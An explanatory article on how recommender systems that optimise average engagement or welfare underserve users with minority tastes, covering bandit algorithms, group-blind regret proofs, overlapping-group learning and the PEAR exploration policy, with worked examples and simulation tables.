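# Recommending for the majority: how it harms users with minority preferences

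## Two groups, one recommender: how the best average choice fails a minority

A recommender system is software that picks the few films, songs, posts, products or news stories a user will see from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Much of what people consume online now reaches them this way. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drove about 80% of the 97 billion hours that Netflix subscribers watched in the first half of 2026.

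A recommender that chooses whatever scores best on average across all users can still serve some of them badly. When tastes differ, the largest group of like-minded users tends to get what it wants, and a smaller group gets what the larger one wants. This can happen without anyone intending it, because larger groups count for more in the average. An example with two groups and three items is enough to show it.

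### How a recommender works

A recommender predicts a reward for each candidate item, fills a slate (the set of items a user sees at one time) with the items that score highest, records how the user responds, and adjusts its predictions. The social network X released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), so outsiders can follow most of these steps. According to X's May 2026 documentation (X, 2026), a neural network estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on a candidate post, including liking it, replying to it, reposting it and blocking its author. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight, positive for a like and negative for a block, and adds up the results. The feed shows the posts with the highest totals after a few adjustments, such as lowering the score of an author who already appears often.

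The reward in that formula is engagement (clicks, watch time, purchases), which a platform can measure and often maximises. Utility is how much a user values what the system recommends, and it is harder to measure. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes part of the gap between engagement and utility to speed, since clicks and views in a busy feed over-represent quick emotional reactions. Even careful studies of recommenders usually measure only engagement. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix data to estimate how much extra viewing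 personalisation produces, and its model describes users' choices rather than their welfare. Welfare here means the sum or average of utility over all users, although it can be defined in other ways, for instance by giving extra weight to the worst-off.

Recommenders predict what one user will like largely from what other users liked, a method called collaborative filtering. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives the example of a man who likes three films. The system finds other people who liked the same three and recommends the other film that most of them enjoyed. The method works well for users whose tastes many others share.

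A recommender also learns only from what it shows. If no member of a group ever sees an item, the system has no direct evidence of what that group thinks of it. Exploration means showing items of uncertain value to find out what users think of them, but *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) notes that less certain recommendations often lower engagement in the short run. Recommendations also shape behaviour, which becomes the next training data, and this feedback loop can sustain an early error. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, users whom the model predicts poorly receive less relevant items, engage less, and so supply less of the data that would correct the predictions.

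### The average over two groups

Suppose that users fall into groups, each with one shared taste. The majority group is the larger and the minority group the smaller. "Minority" refers to numbers and need not coincide with any demographic minority. Let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of the users, and $u_g(x)$ the utility of item $x$ to a member of that group. If one item has to serve everyone, its expected reward is

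$$V(x)=\sum_g p_g\,u_g(x).$$

This assumes that reward equals utility, so the results below do not depend on bad measurement. The average weights each group's utility by the group's size. With four majority users for every minority user, a minority member has to gain more than four times what a majority member loses before the minority's preferred choice has the higher average.

Take a population that is 80% majority and 20% minority, and a catalogue of three items.

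| Item | Utility to a majority user | Utility to a minority user | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 |

Item A has the highest average, 0.04 above C. Each minority user gets 0.1 from A, where C would have given 0.7, while each majority user gains only 0.2 from having A instead of C. The minority user's loss is three times as large as the majority user's gain, but there are four majority users for every minority user, so A still has the higher average. B's average is well below both. B is a niche item, which few users like but those few may like strongly, whereas A and C are popular items, which most users like at least moderately.

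If the minority's share of users is $m$, the averages are $1-0.9m$ for A and $0.8-0.1m$ for C. The two are equal at $m=0.25$, and C is the better choice when the minority is larger than that. At 30%, for example, C averages 0.77 and A 0.73.

The majority's taste has not changed. A is still the majority-optimal recommendation, the one that gives the majority group its highest utility, but C is now the mean-optimal recommendation, the one with the highest average utility over all users. The two optima can differ when the catalogue includes a tolerable compromise, though they often coincide, as they do at 80/20, and people tend to speak as if they always did. Without C, the system would keep showing A until the minority reached half of the population, and then switch to B.

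A longer slate helps less than one might expect if the system fills it by average score. With two slots, that rule selects A and C. If each user then takes the item they prefer, the majority gets 1.0, the minority gets 0.7 and the population average is 0.94. Showing A and B instead would raise the minority to 0.9 and the population average to 0.98, while the majority would stay at 1.0. B has by far the lowest average of the three items, but it is the best one to pair with A because it suits the users whom A does not.

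### Why a system may treat different users alike

A recommender that knows which group the current user belongs to does not need to serve everyone the same item. It can show A to the majority and B to the minority, for an average utility of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Its small share then does not harm the minority, because the recommender chooses each group's item separately, and multiplying all of one group's utilities by 0.2 does not change which item ranks first.

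De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with more unequal groups, two of 100 users and one of 10. A system that can recommend to each group separately gives all three their favourite item, worth 0.9 to each. If it had to recommend a single item to all 210 users, the item with the best average value would be worth 0.2 to the small group.

So the conflict exists only where the system cannot, or does not, tell users apart, at least while the catalogue stays fixed and creators do not react to the size of their audiences. A policy for choosing recommendations is group-aware if it uses the current user's group and group-blind if it ignores it. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) describes a "one-size-fits-all" slate as the best a group-blind platform can do, and proves that the platform's regret, the total utility lost over many rounds against a better-informed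 policy, keeps growing however long the system learns. Some services are group-blind by design, such as a list of the day's most popular items. Most large platforms do personalise, so the remaining question is why personalisation might not reach the minority.

A new user has no history, so the best the system can do is go by the population average and recommend A. The same arithmetic applies when the system has some evidence about the user. If $m$ is the probability that the user belongs to the minority, C becomes the best choice once $m$ exceeds 25%, and B once it exceeds 75%. A minority user therefore has to look quite different from the average user before the system recommends B, the item they like best.

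Too little exploration can have a similar effect even when the groups are known. A system that has tried B only on majority users will have recorded a utility of 0.2. If it applies that estimate to everyone, it has no reason to show B again. Minority users then get C, which is a decent result, and the system never collects the data that would show B was worth more to them.

Another obstacle is the model's limited capacity. Many collaborative filters describe each user and each item by a short list of numbers, typically between 20 and 100 according to De Pasquale and colleagues, and predict a score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If each list had only one number, the score would be the user's number times the item's number, and all users with positive numbers would get the same ranking, whatever their tastes. Such a model, fitted by least squares to complete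 data from the 80/20 population, ranks A first, C second and B last for everybody. Real models use longer lists, and so have more dimensions, but they still tend to favor what the majority likes. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that models with few dimensions recommended much more popular items on all three datasets it used, and *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) found that the share of popular items rose as the number of dimensions fell.

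Niche items also collect fewer interactions than popular ones, so predictions about niche items are less certain. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) divided the users of a music, a film and an anime service by their interest in popular items and tested two algorithms on each. The users with the least interest in popular items always received the least accurate predictions. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) cites studies that also found unequal service by language, gender and age. Ling and Ziani list Chaney and colleagues (2018) among earlier researchers who showed that collaborative filtering narrows what people consume.

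The Netflix study gives some idea of how far better technology can shrink the problem. In the model used by Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, the recommender identifies a user's best title with some probability and otherwise falls back on a hit, so better inference makes the fallback rarer. They then used an experiment on 8.5 million subscribers, in which one arm kept an old version of the algorithm for 60 days in early 2025 while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements moved recommendations away from the top 5% of titles, lowered a standard index of concentration by 5.7%, and raised viewing hours by 0.37%.

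Nearly all of that shift went to moderately popular titles, with little change for the bottom half of the catalogue. The experiment counted titles and did not follow groups of users with a shared taste, so it is indirect evidence about minorities. Still, it suggests that better prediction helps people with somewhat unusual tastes well before it helps people with rare ones.

### Majority by heads, by data and by revenue

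The example weights each group by its number of users. A platform that maximises average reward per visit instead weights each group by its number of visits, which can change the best choice. In the 80/20 population, C overtakes A once the average minority user visits over a third more often than the average majority user, because the minority then accounts for more than 25% of visits. De Pasquale and colleagues allow for this in their own example, where a group's "size" can mean either its number of users or its traffic.

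For a system that learns from past behaviour, a group's weight in the data may matter more than either. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) define the majority this way, as the group whose ratings account for the stronger patterns in the table of users and items. A simplified model of that table loses the weaker patterns first. A minority by headcount might avoid this loss by being very active. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found, in several standard datasets, unexpectedly many highly active users among those with niche tastes and unexpectedly few among those with mainstream tastes.

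The study labels users as niche if their items are less popular than the median user's, so its niche group is about half of all users rather than a small minority. Niche users may also consume more partly because anyone who consumes a great deal runs out of popular items and moves on to more obscure ones. Their greater activity may not help them much if they spread it over many different items, because there would still be little data on each one.

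Ranking groups of users by revenue gives yet another ordering. Pinterest (2025) reported 600 million monthly users for the third quarter of 2025, of whom 103 million, or 17%, were in the United States and Canada. Users there generated $786 million of the company's $1,049 million in revenue, or 75% (Media in Canada, *Pinterest reports Q3 revenue growth, record users*, 2025). That is $7.64 per user, against roughly $0.53 elsewhere. A year later the total had grown to 661 million users, and the company still earned far more from users in the United States and Europe than from the rest of the world (Hutchinson, *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3*, 2026).

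These figures don't show that Pinterest weights its recommendations by revenue, and they compare regions rather than groups with different tastes. But the incentive to weight by revenue is clear. Suppose each member of the 20% group in the example brought in fourteen times as much money as a member of the 80% group, which is about the ratio between regions at Pinterest. A system that weighted users by revenue would then give the smaller group 78% of the total weight. B would have the highest average, at 0.74 against 0.72 for C and 0.30 for A, and four out of five users would get an item worth only 0.2 to them.

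## A recommender that cannot tell its users apart

Ling and Ziani use a simple model to prove that a group-blind platform keeps losing welfare, however long it learns. They also use it to compare three algorithms that take account of a user's groups. Groups can overlap in the model, which makes this remedy harder than it first looks.

### The model and its three kinds of regret

Users arrive one per round for $T$ rounds, and each may belong to several groups. In each round the platform picks a slate of $K$ items from a catalogue of $n$, and the user scores each item in the slate between 0 and $V_{\max}$. The platform never learns how the user would have scored the other items. The round's welfare, $W_t$, is the sum of the $K$ scores. As in the A/B/C example, the scores measure utility correctly.

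Ling and Ziani measure regret against three benchmarks. For total regret, the benchmark is the welfare from showing each user the best slate for someone with exactly their attributes. Group regret covers only the rounds in which a member of group $k$ arrives, and its benchmark is the single slate with the highest average value to that group. Intersection regret does the same for users who share an exact combination of memberships, such as those who belong to the mystery and history clubs and to no others. If $B$ is the average value of the fully personalised slates and $b_k$ the value of group $k$'s best single slate, then

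$$R_{\text{total}}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(B-\mathbb{E}[W_t]\bigr),\qquad R_k(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\text{user } t\text{ is in group }k\}\,(b_k-W_t)\bigr].$$

How fast these sums grow matters most. The average loss per round tends to zero if regret grows more slowly than $T$, say with $\sqrt{T}$, but never shrinks if regret grows in proportion to $T$. Group regret can be negative, because a policy that treats members of a group differently may beat the group's best single slate.

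### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Statisticians call the platform's task a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple rule for it called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In Ling and Ziani's version, the platform computes an index for each item $j$ in round $t$,

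$$I_{j,t}=\hat v_j+V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_j}},$$

where $\hat v_j$ is the item's average score so far and $N_j$ is the number of times the platform has shown it. The platform then shows the $K$ items with the highest indices. An item it has never shown has an infinite index, so everything gets at least one trial.

The square root term allows for uncertainty and shrinks as the item collects scores. Suppose $V_{\max}=1$ and 1,000 rounds have passed. An item with an average of 0.7 over 900 showings has an index of about 0.82. An item with an average of 0.5 over 100 showings has an index of about 0.87, so UCB shows the second one next. As Aleksandrs Slivkins explains in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an item has a high index because it has done well, because the system knows little about it, or both, and either is a good reason to try it.

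UCB soon shows inferior items only rarely. Auer and colleagues prove that if an item's average value is $\Delta$ below the best item's, on a scale from 0 to 1, UCB shows it at most about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ rounds.

### Why a group-blind policy keeps losing

In this model, a group-blind platform chooses a slate without knowing anything about the user who has arrived, so a slate's expected value is its average value over the whole population. Let $S^*$ be the slate with the highest average. However much the platform has learned, its expected value in a round can't exceed that of $S^*$. Choosing among slates at random doesn't help, because the expected value is then an average of the slates' values, which can't exceed the highest of them.

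Suppose group $k$ makes up a share $\alpha$ of arrivals, and some other slate is worth $d$ more per visit to the group's members than $S^*$ is. A group-aware platform could show that slate to the group and $S^*$ to everyone else, and would earn $\alpha d$ more per round. Full personalisation would earn at least as much. The group-blind policy therefore has a total regret of at least $\alpha d\,T$, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

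A platform that knew every item's population average from the start would lose the same amount, so more data about the population can't remove the loss. The argument requires only that some group would be better served by a different slate from the one that is best for the population.

Ling and Ziani give an example in which the majority is two thirds of users. Let $r$ be the smaller of $K$ and $n-K$. The catalogue contains $K-r$ items worth $V_{\max}$ to everyone, $r$ items worth $V_{\max}$ to the majority and nothing to the minority, and $r$ items with the reverse values. Any remaining items are worth a tenth of $V_{\max}$. A group-aware platform can give every user $K$ items worth $V_{\max}$. The best group-blind slate combines the common items with the majority's $r$ favourites, which gives users an average value of $(K-r)V_{\max}+\tfrac{2}{3}rV_{\max}$. This is $rV_{\max}/3$ less per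 round than the group-aware platform provides.

With one slot, $r$ is 1 and there are no common items. The platform shows the majority's item to everybody. Majority users get $V_{\max}$, the most they could get, while each minority user gets nothing and loses $V_{\max}$. One visitor in three belongs to the minority, so the average loss is $V_{\max}/3$ per round, and the minority bears all of it.

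UCB does no better than the proof allows. Over a million rounds with $V_{\max}=1$, the two items' averages are 2/3 and 1/3, and the bound from Auer and colleagues implies that UCB shows the minority's item at most about 1,000 times. They define regret relative to the best single item, as is usual in the bandit literature. By that standard UCB does very well, losing at most about 333 in total. Compared with a platform that can tell the groups apart, however, it loses at least 333,333.

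*Recommendation Systems with Unfairness and Feedback Loops*, a student poster by Patterson from Georgia Tech, reports the same outcome for one slot. The probability of showing the majority's preferred item tends to one, and the gap between the groups' cumulative utilities grows at least in proportion to time. In Patterson's simulation, the groups did about equally well while the algorithm was still exploring, and the minority fell behind as it settled on one item. So exploration protects the minority only because the algorithm hasn't yet learned which item the majority prefers.

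A group-blind platform could share the loss more evenly by tossing a coin between the two items. Both groups would then get half of $V_{\max}$ on average, but average welfare would fall from two thirds of $V_{\max}$ to one half.

For longer slates, the size of the loss depends on the assumption that a slate's value is the sum of its items' values. With two slots and at least four items, the group-blind optimum in this example is to show two majority items, which are worth 2 to a majority user and 0 to a minority user when $V_{\max}=1$. Adding values may suit a playlist, where people hear every song. If people choose one film from the slate, the platform can show one favourite of each group and fully satisfy everyone. The general argument still holds under this second measure of welfare, but this example no longer meets its condition, because the same slate is best for both groups.

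### Learning when groups overlap

If every user belonged to exactly one group, the platform could run a separate copy of UCB for each group. Overlapping memberships complicate this because $G$ groups allow up to $2^G$ combinations. Eight book clubs allow up to 256 combinations, and twenty allow up to about a million.

Intersection-Fitting, the most direct of Ling and Ziani's three algorithms, runs a separate copy of UCB for every combination that occurs and shares no data between copies. Ling and Ziani prove that its regret for each combination grows more slowly than the number of visits, so it eventually learns what each kind of user wants, but this can take a long time. If 200,000 visits were spread evenly over 256 combinations, each copy would get about 781. With 15 items and one slot, the proven limit on the loss after 781 visits is higher than the loss from recommending something worthless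 on every visit when the user could have had $V_{\max}$. The algorithm usually does much better than its guarantee, but a rare combination would have far fewer than 781 visits, and its copy could not use data from similar users.

The other two algorithms pool data. They keep one table of item averages per group, plus one for the whole population, so eight clubs need nine tables.

- Inner-Outer UCB uses the tables of the current user's groups, and the population table, to draw up one candidate slate each. It shows the slate with the highest average index and updates only the table that the slate came from.
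- Group-Item UCB gives each item the highest index it has in any of those tables, then shows the $K$ items that score best. A single slate can therefore mix items from several groups. It updates only the table that supplied each item's winning index.

With one slot the two are identical.

Pooling reduces the data needed, but a group's average can be wrong for some of its members. Ling and Ziani construct a case with two groups, A and B, and two items, $x$ and $y$.

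| Users | Share of arrivals | Value of $x$ | Value of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A only | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| In both A and B | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| In B only | 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

Users who belong only to A outnumber those in both groups by eight to one, so the estimate for $x$ in A's table is about 8/9 or more. No table's estimate for $y$ can exceed 0.6. When a user in both groups arrives, the algorithm therefore nearly always shows $x$, which is worth nothing to them. They report a score of 0, but these few zeros barely lower an average made up mostly of ones. Group B could earn 0.11 per round from $y$ but gets at most 0.06, and this loss continues as long as the system runs. Even though the platform knows everyone's groups, it still shows the minority within A what the rest of A likes.

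Earlier algorithms for overlapping groups had much stronger guarantees. Blum and Lykouris, in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019), used "sleeping experts", predictors that are active only when a member of their group arrives, and showed how to keep regret low for every group at once. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, made the approach fast enough for large classes of models. When they used it to predict medical costs and incomes, errors were lower across the groups than with a single regression for everyone. But their method requires knowing, after each round, how well every possible prediction would have done. With medical costs, every prediction can be checked against the true cost. A recommender that shows one film gets no ratings for the others, so Ling and Ziani's adaptation of the method loses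 its guarantee.

### Two simulations with opposite results

Ling and Ziani tested the algorithms on data from Goodreads, a site for readers, and BoardGameGeek, a site for board-game players. The user groups were eight book clubs on Goodreads and nine themes on BoardGameGeek, based on the games users had rated. The main catalogues had 15 items each. The figures below are final regret in rating points, measured at the level of exact combinations of groups, and lower is better. Each is an average over five runs, with 200,000 rounds per run for Goodreads and 10 million for BoardGameGeek.

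| Simulation | Slots | Group-blind UCB | Intersection-Fitting | Inner-Outer | Group-Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads | 1 | 728 | 514 | 44 | 44 |
| Goodreads | 3 | 1,970 | 813 | 516 | 54 |
| Goodreads | 5 | 2,250 | 615 | 1,097 | 13 |
| BoardGameGeek | 1 | 89,014 | 36,948 | 61,128 | 61,128 |
| BoardGameGeek | 3 | 155,000 | 37,109 | 76,915 | 74,694 |
| BoardGameGeek | 5 | 212,756 | 33,921 | 79,981 | 74,248 |

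The group-blind policy does worst in every row. Group-Item does best by far on Goodreads, where Inner-Outer falls behind as the slate grows, plausibly because it has to take the whole slate from one table and so can't combine the favourites of two clubs. On BoardGameGeek, Intersection-Fitting always does best.

The reversal follows largely from how the simulations assign tastes. The Goodreads memberships are real, but Ling and Ziani constructed the preferences. They gave each book a mix of genres and set each user's taste to the average of the tastes of their clubs. A member of the mystery and history clubs therefore likes a blend of the two, so data from either club is informative about them. For BoardGameGeek, they used the actual average ratings from each exact combination of users. Players who like both war games and fantasy games need not resemble other players of either genre, so pooled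 averages can mislead.

Two other features of the BoardGameGeek simulation favour Intersection-Fitting. The simulation ran fifty times as long, which gave the separate learners much more time to catch up. It also treats a combination's average rating for a game as its true taste, even if that average comes from a single rating. Some of the differences between combinations must therefore be due to chance, but the simulation keeps them fixed, so an algorithm that learns each combination separately is rewarded for finding them.

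Ling and Ziani also removed broadly liked games from the catalogue, which they defined as those in the top 15% for at least half of the themes in which they were evaluated. A group-blind platform would recommend these games as a compromise, so the simulation probably overstates how much such a platform would lose with a normal catalogue. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the size of the gaps between them.

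Larger catalogues of 72 items show both weaknesses more clearly. With one slot on Goodreads, Intersection-Fitting ended with a regret of 706 after 200,000 rounds of separate learning, only 11% below the group-blind policy's 797. With one slot on BoardGameGeek, the pooled algorithms used group data so badly that they ended with slightly more regret than the group-blind policy, which didn't use it (about 317,000 against 306,000).

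### What it costs to learn about a small group

Even an ideal algorithm has to learn a group's tastes from its members' visits, and a small group supplies fewer of them. Ling and Ziani prove that, for any algorithm that sees scores only for the items it shows, there is some population in which group $k$'s regret is at least

$$R_k(T)\ \ge\ \frac{V_{\max}}{16e}\sqrt{\alpha_k T},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the group's share of arrivals and $e\approx 2.718$.

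The square root arises because small differences take many visits to detect. Suppose the group likes one item half the time and another slightly more or slightly less often, and only its own members' scores can reveal which. After $s$ visits, chance alone moves an average score by roughly $1/\sqrt{s}$, so the platform can't reliably detect a smaller difference. If the true difference is about this size, the platform will often choose wrongly and lose about $1/\sqrt{s}$ per visit, or about $\sqrt{s}$ over $s$ visits.

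The group makes $\alpha_k T$ visits on average. Dividing the bound by that number gives a loss per visit of at least

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{16e\sqrt{\alpha_k T}},$$

which is larger for smaller groups. A group with a hundredth of another's visits has a bound one tenth as large in total and ten times as large per visit. If members of both groups visit equally often, the same ratio holds per member, and the smaller group needs a hundred times as long to bring its loss per visit down to the same level. The amounts are small, only about 0.0002 of $V_{\max}$ per visit for a group with 10,000 visits. The bound also describes a worst case, so a small group with obvious tastes may well do better than a large one with subtle tastes. Unlike the loss under a group-blind policy, this one fades with time.

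Minority users can get worse recommendations when they share a learner with the majority, even though sharing brings in more data. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this for a version of UCB that predicts value from features of the user and the item. In one example, the minority's regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$ when the algorithm serves everyone but stays constant when it serves the minority alone. A slight change to the example reverses the result. No algorithm can come close to the better of the two outcomes in every case, although the problem nearly disappears when users and items are varied enough.

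Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call that example "somewhat pathological", because it depends on a time horizon chosen to fit the case, and the harm vanishes as the horizon grows without limit. They focus instead on who has to try the bad items. Suppose that group A can receive items 1 and 2, group B can receive items 1 and 3, and item 1 is the least valuable and item 3 the most. The system has to show item 1 to someone to learn that it is the worst choice for both groups. Showing it to A loses less value, because A's alternative, item 2, is worse than B's, item 3. A policy that minimises total regret therefore tests item 1 only on A, and B benefits from the result without having to try it.

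Baek and Farias prove that UCB behaves in this way, and that it can push the burden of exploration onto whichever group starts out worse off. They propose a rule that divides the gains from shared learning more evenly. In a case study of dosing for warfarin, a blood thinner, the rule balanced those gains across groups defined by race and age for a small increase in total regret. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead minimises the regret of the group that loses most. Both models assume that an item is worth the same to every group that can receive it, so what the system learns from one group applies to the others. When tastes differ, a small group gains less from what the system learns from other groups.

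### How far the result reaches

In Ling and Ziani's theorem, a "group-blind" policy ignores everything about the user, including demographic labels, history and location. The theorem therefore does not cover a platform that never records anyone's group but does use what they watched last week.

A policy with no information about its users can perform much worse than a personalized one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that Netflix would lose 12% of its engagement if it recommended titles by popularity alone. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a USC Marshall news article, describes a more direct test, an experiment by Tianshu Sun and colleagues on 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform. For some of them, the home page stopped using personal data to choose products, including demographic data and past browsing, clicks and purchases.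 This makes the policy close to group-blind in the strict sense. The number of different products on the home page fell from 4 million to around 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, and the top 1,000 took 90% of the slots. Clicks per recommendation fell by 75%.

The Netflix percentage comes from a model and covers all viewing, including titles that people search for themselves, while Alibaba's covers only clicks on recommendations. In the Alibaba experiment, sales fell by 90% for small and medium-sized sellers and by 79% for leading ones. Among customers, browsing and purchases fell most for women, newer users and people in smaller cities and towns. Nobody checked whether these groups had unusual tastes, so the experiment supports the theorem's prediction about concentration better than its prediction about minorities.

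The theorem's argument applies to any set of users the system can't tell apart. Suppose a platform knows that someone belongs to the mystery club but not whether they like gentle or violent mysteries. If the two kinds of reader need different slates, the platform loses a constant amount per round within that club. Ling and Ziani include this loss in their formula for total regret. It is zero in their simulations only because the simulated users differ in nothing but club or theme membership. On a real platform, the loss depends on how quickly a user's own behaviour reveals the preferences that the labels leave out.

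Several models treat a user's type as hidden and infer it from the user's responses. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) describes the basic method. If the system already knows how each type of user tends to respond, it can soon identify a new user's type from their reactions. Differences in how people use a rating scale can make this harder. Two users may rank every item in the same order while one scores everything two points lower, and *Latent Order Bandits* (2026) notes that a system that compares average scores would then need a prohibitive number of clusters. Both papers propose defining types by the order of users' preferences instead.

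When users return often, the system may not need to know the types in advance. Bresler, Chen and Shah (2014), in *A Latent Source Model for Online Collaborative Filtering*, analyse an algorithm that sometimes asks all users to rate the same items, finds those who agree, and recommends what similar users liked. With $k$ types of user and $m$ items, it can reach nearly the best possible performance after a learning period that grows only a little faster than $\log(km)$. The theorem requires on the order of $km$ users. Bresler and colleagues assume that every type is equally common, so each type has on the order of $m$ users. The guarantee doesn't cover a type much smaller than the others, where the algorithm would have fewer similar users to learn from.

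## A platform that maximises engagement and never tests niche items

A group-blind platform keeps losing welfare because it can't tell its users apart, but *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a platform that could learn each user's taste. The platform serves the same user repeatedly, and one well-chosen recommendation would usually reveal what that user likes. However, making that recommendation loses a few clicks, and if the minority is small enough, a platform that maximises only clicks gets more of them by never making it.

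The model dates from 2024 and is theoretical. Later work has extended the argument about exploration, and several platforms have published experiments relevant to what a platform loses by exploring.

### Two slots and the option to leave

On each visit the platform fills two slots. The user picks one of the two items or takes the outside option, worth 0, such as closing the app. A popular item has the same positive value to everyone. A niche item is worth $(1-p)/p$ to a fraction $p$ of users, the minority, and $-1$ to the rest. The average value of a niche item over all users is always zero, so the smaller the minority, the more each member likes it. If the minority is 1% of users, each member values a niche item at 99. The platform knows these numbers but doesn't know whether a given user is in the minority.

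Moods vary, so on each visit every option's value, including the outside option's, also gets a random shock with a mean of zero. The user picks whichever option then has the highest total. With shocks from a Gumbel distribution, this is the logit model, a standard description of choice in economics. For a user who values the two items at $a$ and $b$, it gives

$$E=\frac{e^{a}+e^{b}}{1+e^{a}+e^{b}},\qquad U=\ln\bigl(1+e^{a}+e^{b}\bigr).$$

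Engagement, $E$, is the probability that the user picks either item. Utility, $U$, is the expected value of whatever the user picks, including the shock. Two popular items worth 1 each give $E=0.845$ and $U=1.86$. Utility is above 1 because the user picks the best of three options once the shocks are included.

The platform adds up engagement over all of a user's visits, and each visit counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before. This discount factor can represent the probability that the user comes back after each visit, in which case a $\delta$ of 0.99 means 100 visits on average.

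### Why never testing can maximise engagement

Suppose the popular items are worth 1 and the platform replaces one of them with a niche item. For a majority user, engagement on that visit falls from 0.845 to 0.755. A minority user will almost certainly pick the niche item, so their engagement rises from 0.845 to about 1, a gain of 0.155 on that visit and every later one.

With $\delta=0.99$, the platform gains about 15.5 clicks in total from finding a minority user. It loses about 0.1 of a click per majority user by testing, because most of them need only one test. Multiplying each figure by the group's share of users shows that testing increases total clicks only if the minority makes up more than about 0.6% of users. This break-even share is about 6% if users make ten visits on average, and about 0.06% if they make a thousand.

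Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor below 1, always showing popular items is the only policy that maximises engagement when the minority is small enough. Because everyone values popular items equally, the platform learns nothing about a user's taste for niche items from their choices among popular ones. It therefore has no more reason to test a niche item on the user's hundredth visit than on the first.

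In the theorem, the platform's patience is fixed and the minority shrinks. If the minority's size is fixed instead, a platform whose users return often enough will run the test just to increase engagement. Engagement and utility therefore conflict when the minority is small relative to the number of visits a user makes.

### What a click count leaves out

Since $U=-\ln(1-E)$, the slate with the highest engagement for any single user also has the highest utility for that user. The conflict appears only when the platform averages over users, because engagement can't go above 1 while utility has no upper limit. Raising a user's engagement from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 2.3 to utility, the same as raising it from 0 to 0.9, but it adds only 0.009 of a click.

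Suppose one user values a niche item at 9 and another values it at 99. When the platform shows that item beside a popular one, the first user clicks one of the two on all but about one visit in 8,000, and the second practically always does. Both produce about one click per visit, so the platform couldn't tell them apart from any realistic browsing history. An average of clicks therefore counts how many people like an item at least moderately, but reflects almost nothing of how much they like it.

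Every click in this model is sincere, so the problem differs from the more familiar complaint that people click on things they later regret, which is the subject of *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024). It also differs from the question of whether a click reflects any value at all. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) addresses that question with a statistical model that treats value as a hidden quantity to be inferred, and applies the model to millions of Twitter users.

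Surveys can ask users how strongly they like something, but few users see them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't determine the absolute level of a user's satisfaction, and describes a questionnaire that appeared on about 0.5% of video views. Platforms may also collect information about the strength of preferences and then discard it. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. Meta converts the answers to yes or no before training its model on them, partly to reduce noise. Netflix lets users give a title one or two thumbs up, but Aridor and colleagues count both as a single positive rating in their experiment.

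### PEAR: one popular item, one niche item

Besbes and colleagues propose a policy called PEAR, for "posterior-based exploration-driven adaptive recommendations". It works as follows.

1. Start from the belief that a new user belongs to the minority with probability $p$.
2. Show one popular item and one niche item.
3. Update the belief from what the user picks, using Bayes' rule.
4. If the belief has fallen, go back to showing two popular items. Otherwise, keep the niche item in the slate.

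Suppose 1% of users are in the minority and popular items are worth 1. A minority user picks the niche item almost every time, while a majority user picks it 9% of the time because of the random shocks. If a user picks it on the first visit, the platform's belief that the user is in the minority rises from 1% to about 10%. A second pick raises it to 55% and a third to 93%. If the user picks anything else, the belief drops almost to zero and the test ends, as happens with 91% of majority users on their first visit.

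When the minority is very small, the first visit lowers average engagement from 0.845 to 0.755, or by 10.6%. Majority users, who are nearly everyone, see their utility on that visit fall by 24%, from 1.86 to 1.41. Minority users gain almost $(1-p)/p$ each, and since they are a fraction $p$ of users, they add almost exactly 1 to the average however few they are. Average utility therefore rises by 29.3% to 2.41, with all of the gain going to the minority.

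On later visits the majority sees popular items again, and the minority keeps its gain. The table compares PEAR with always showing popular items, as $p$ approaches zero.

| Discount factor | Average number of visits | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first visit only) | 1 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | 10 | about −1% | about +51% |
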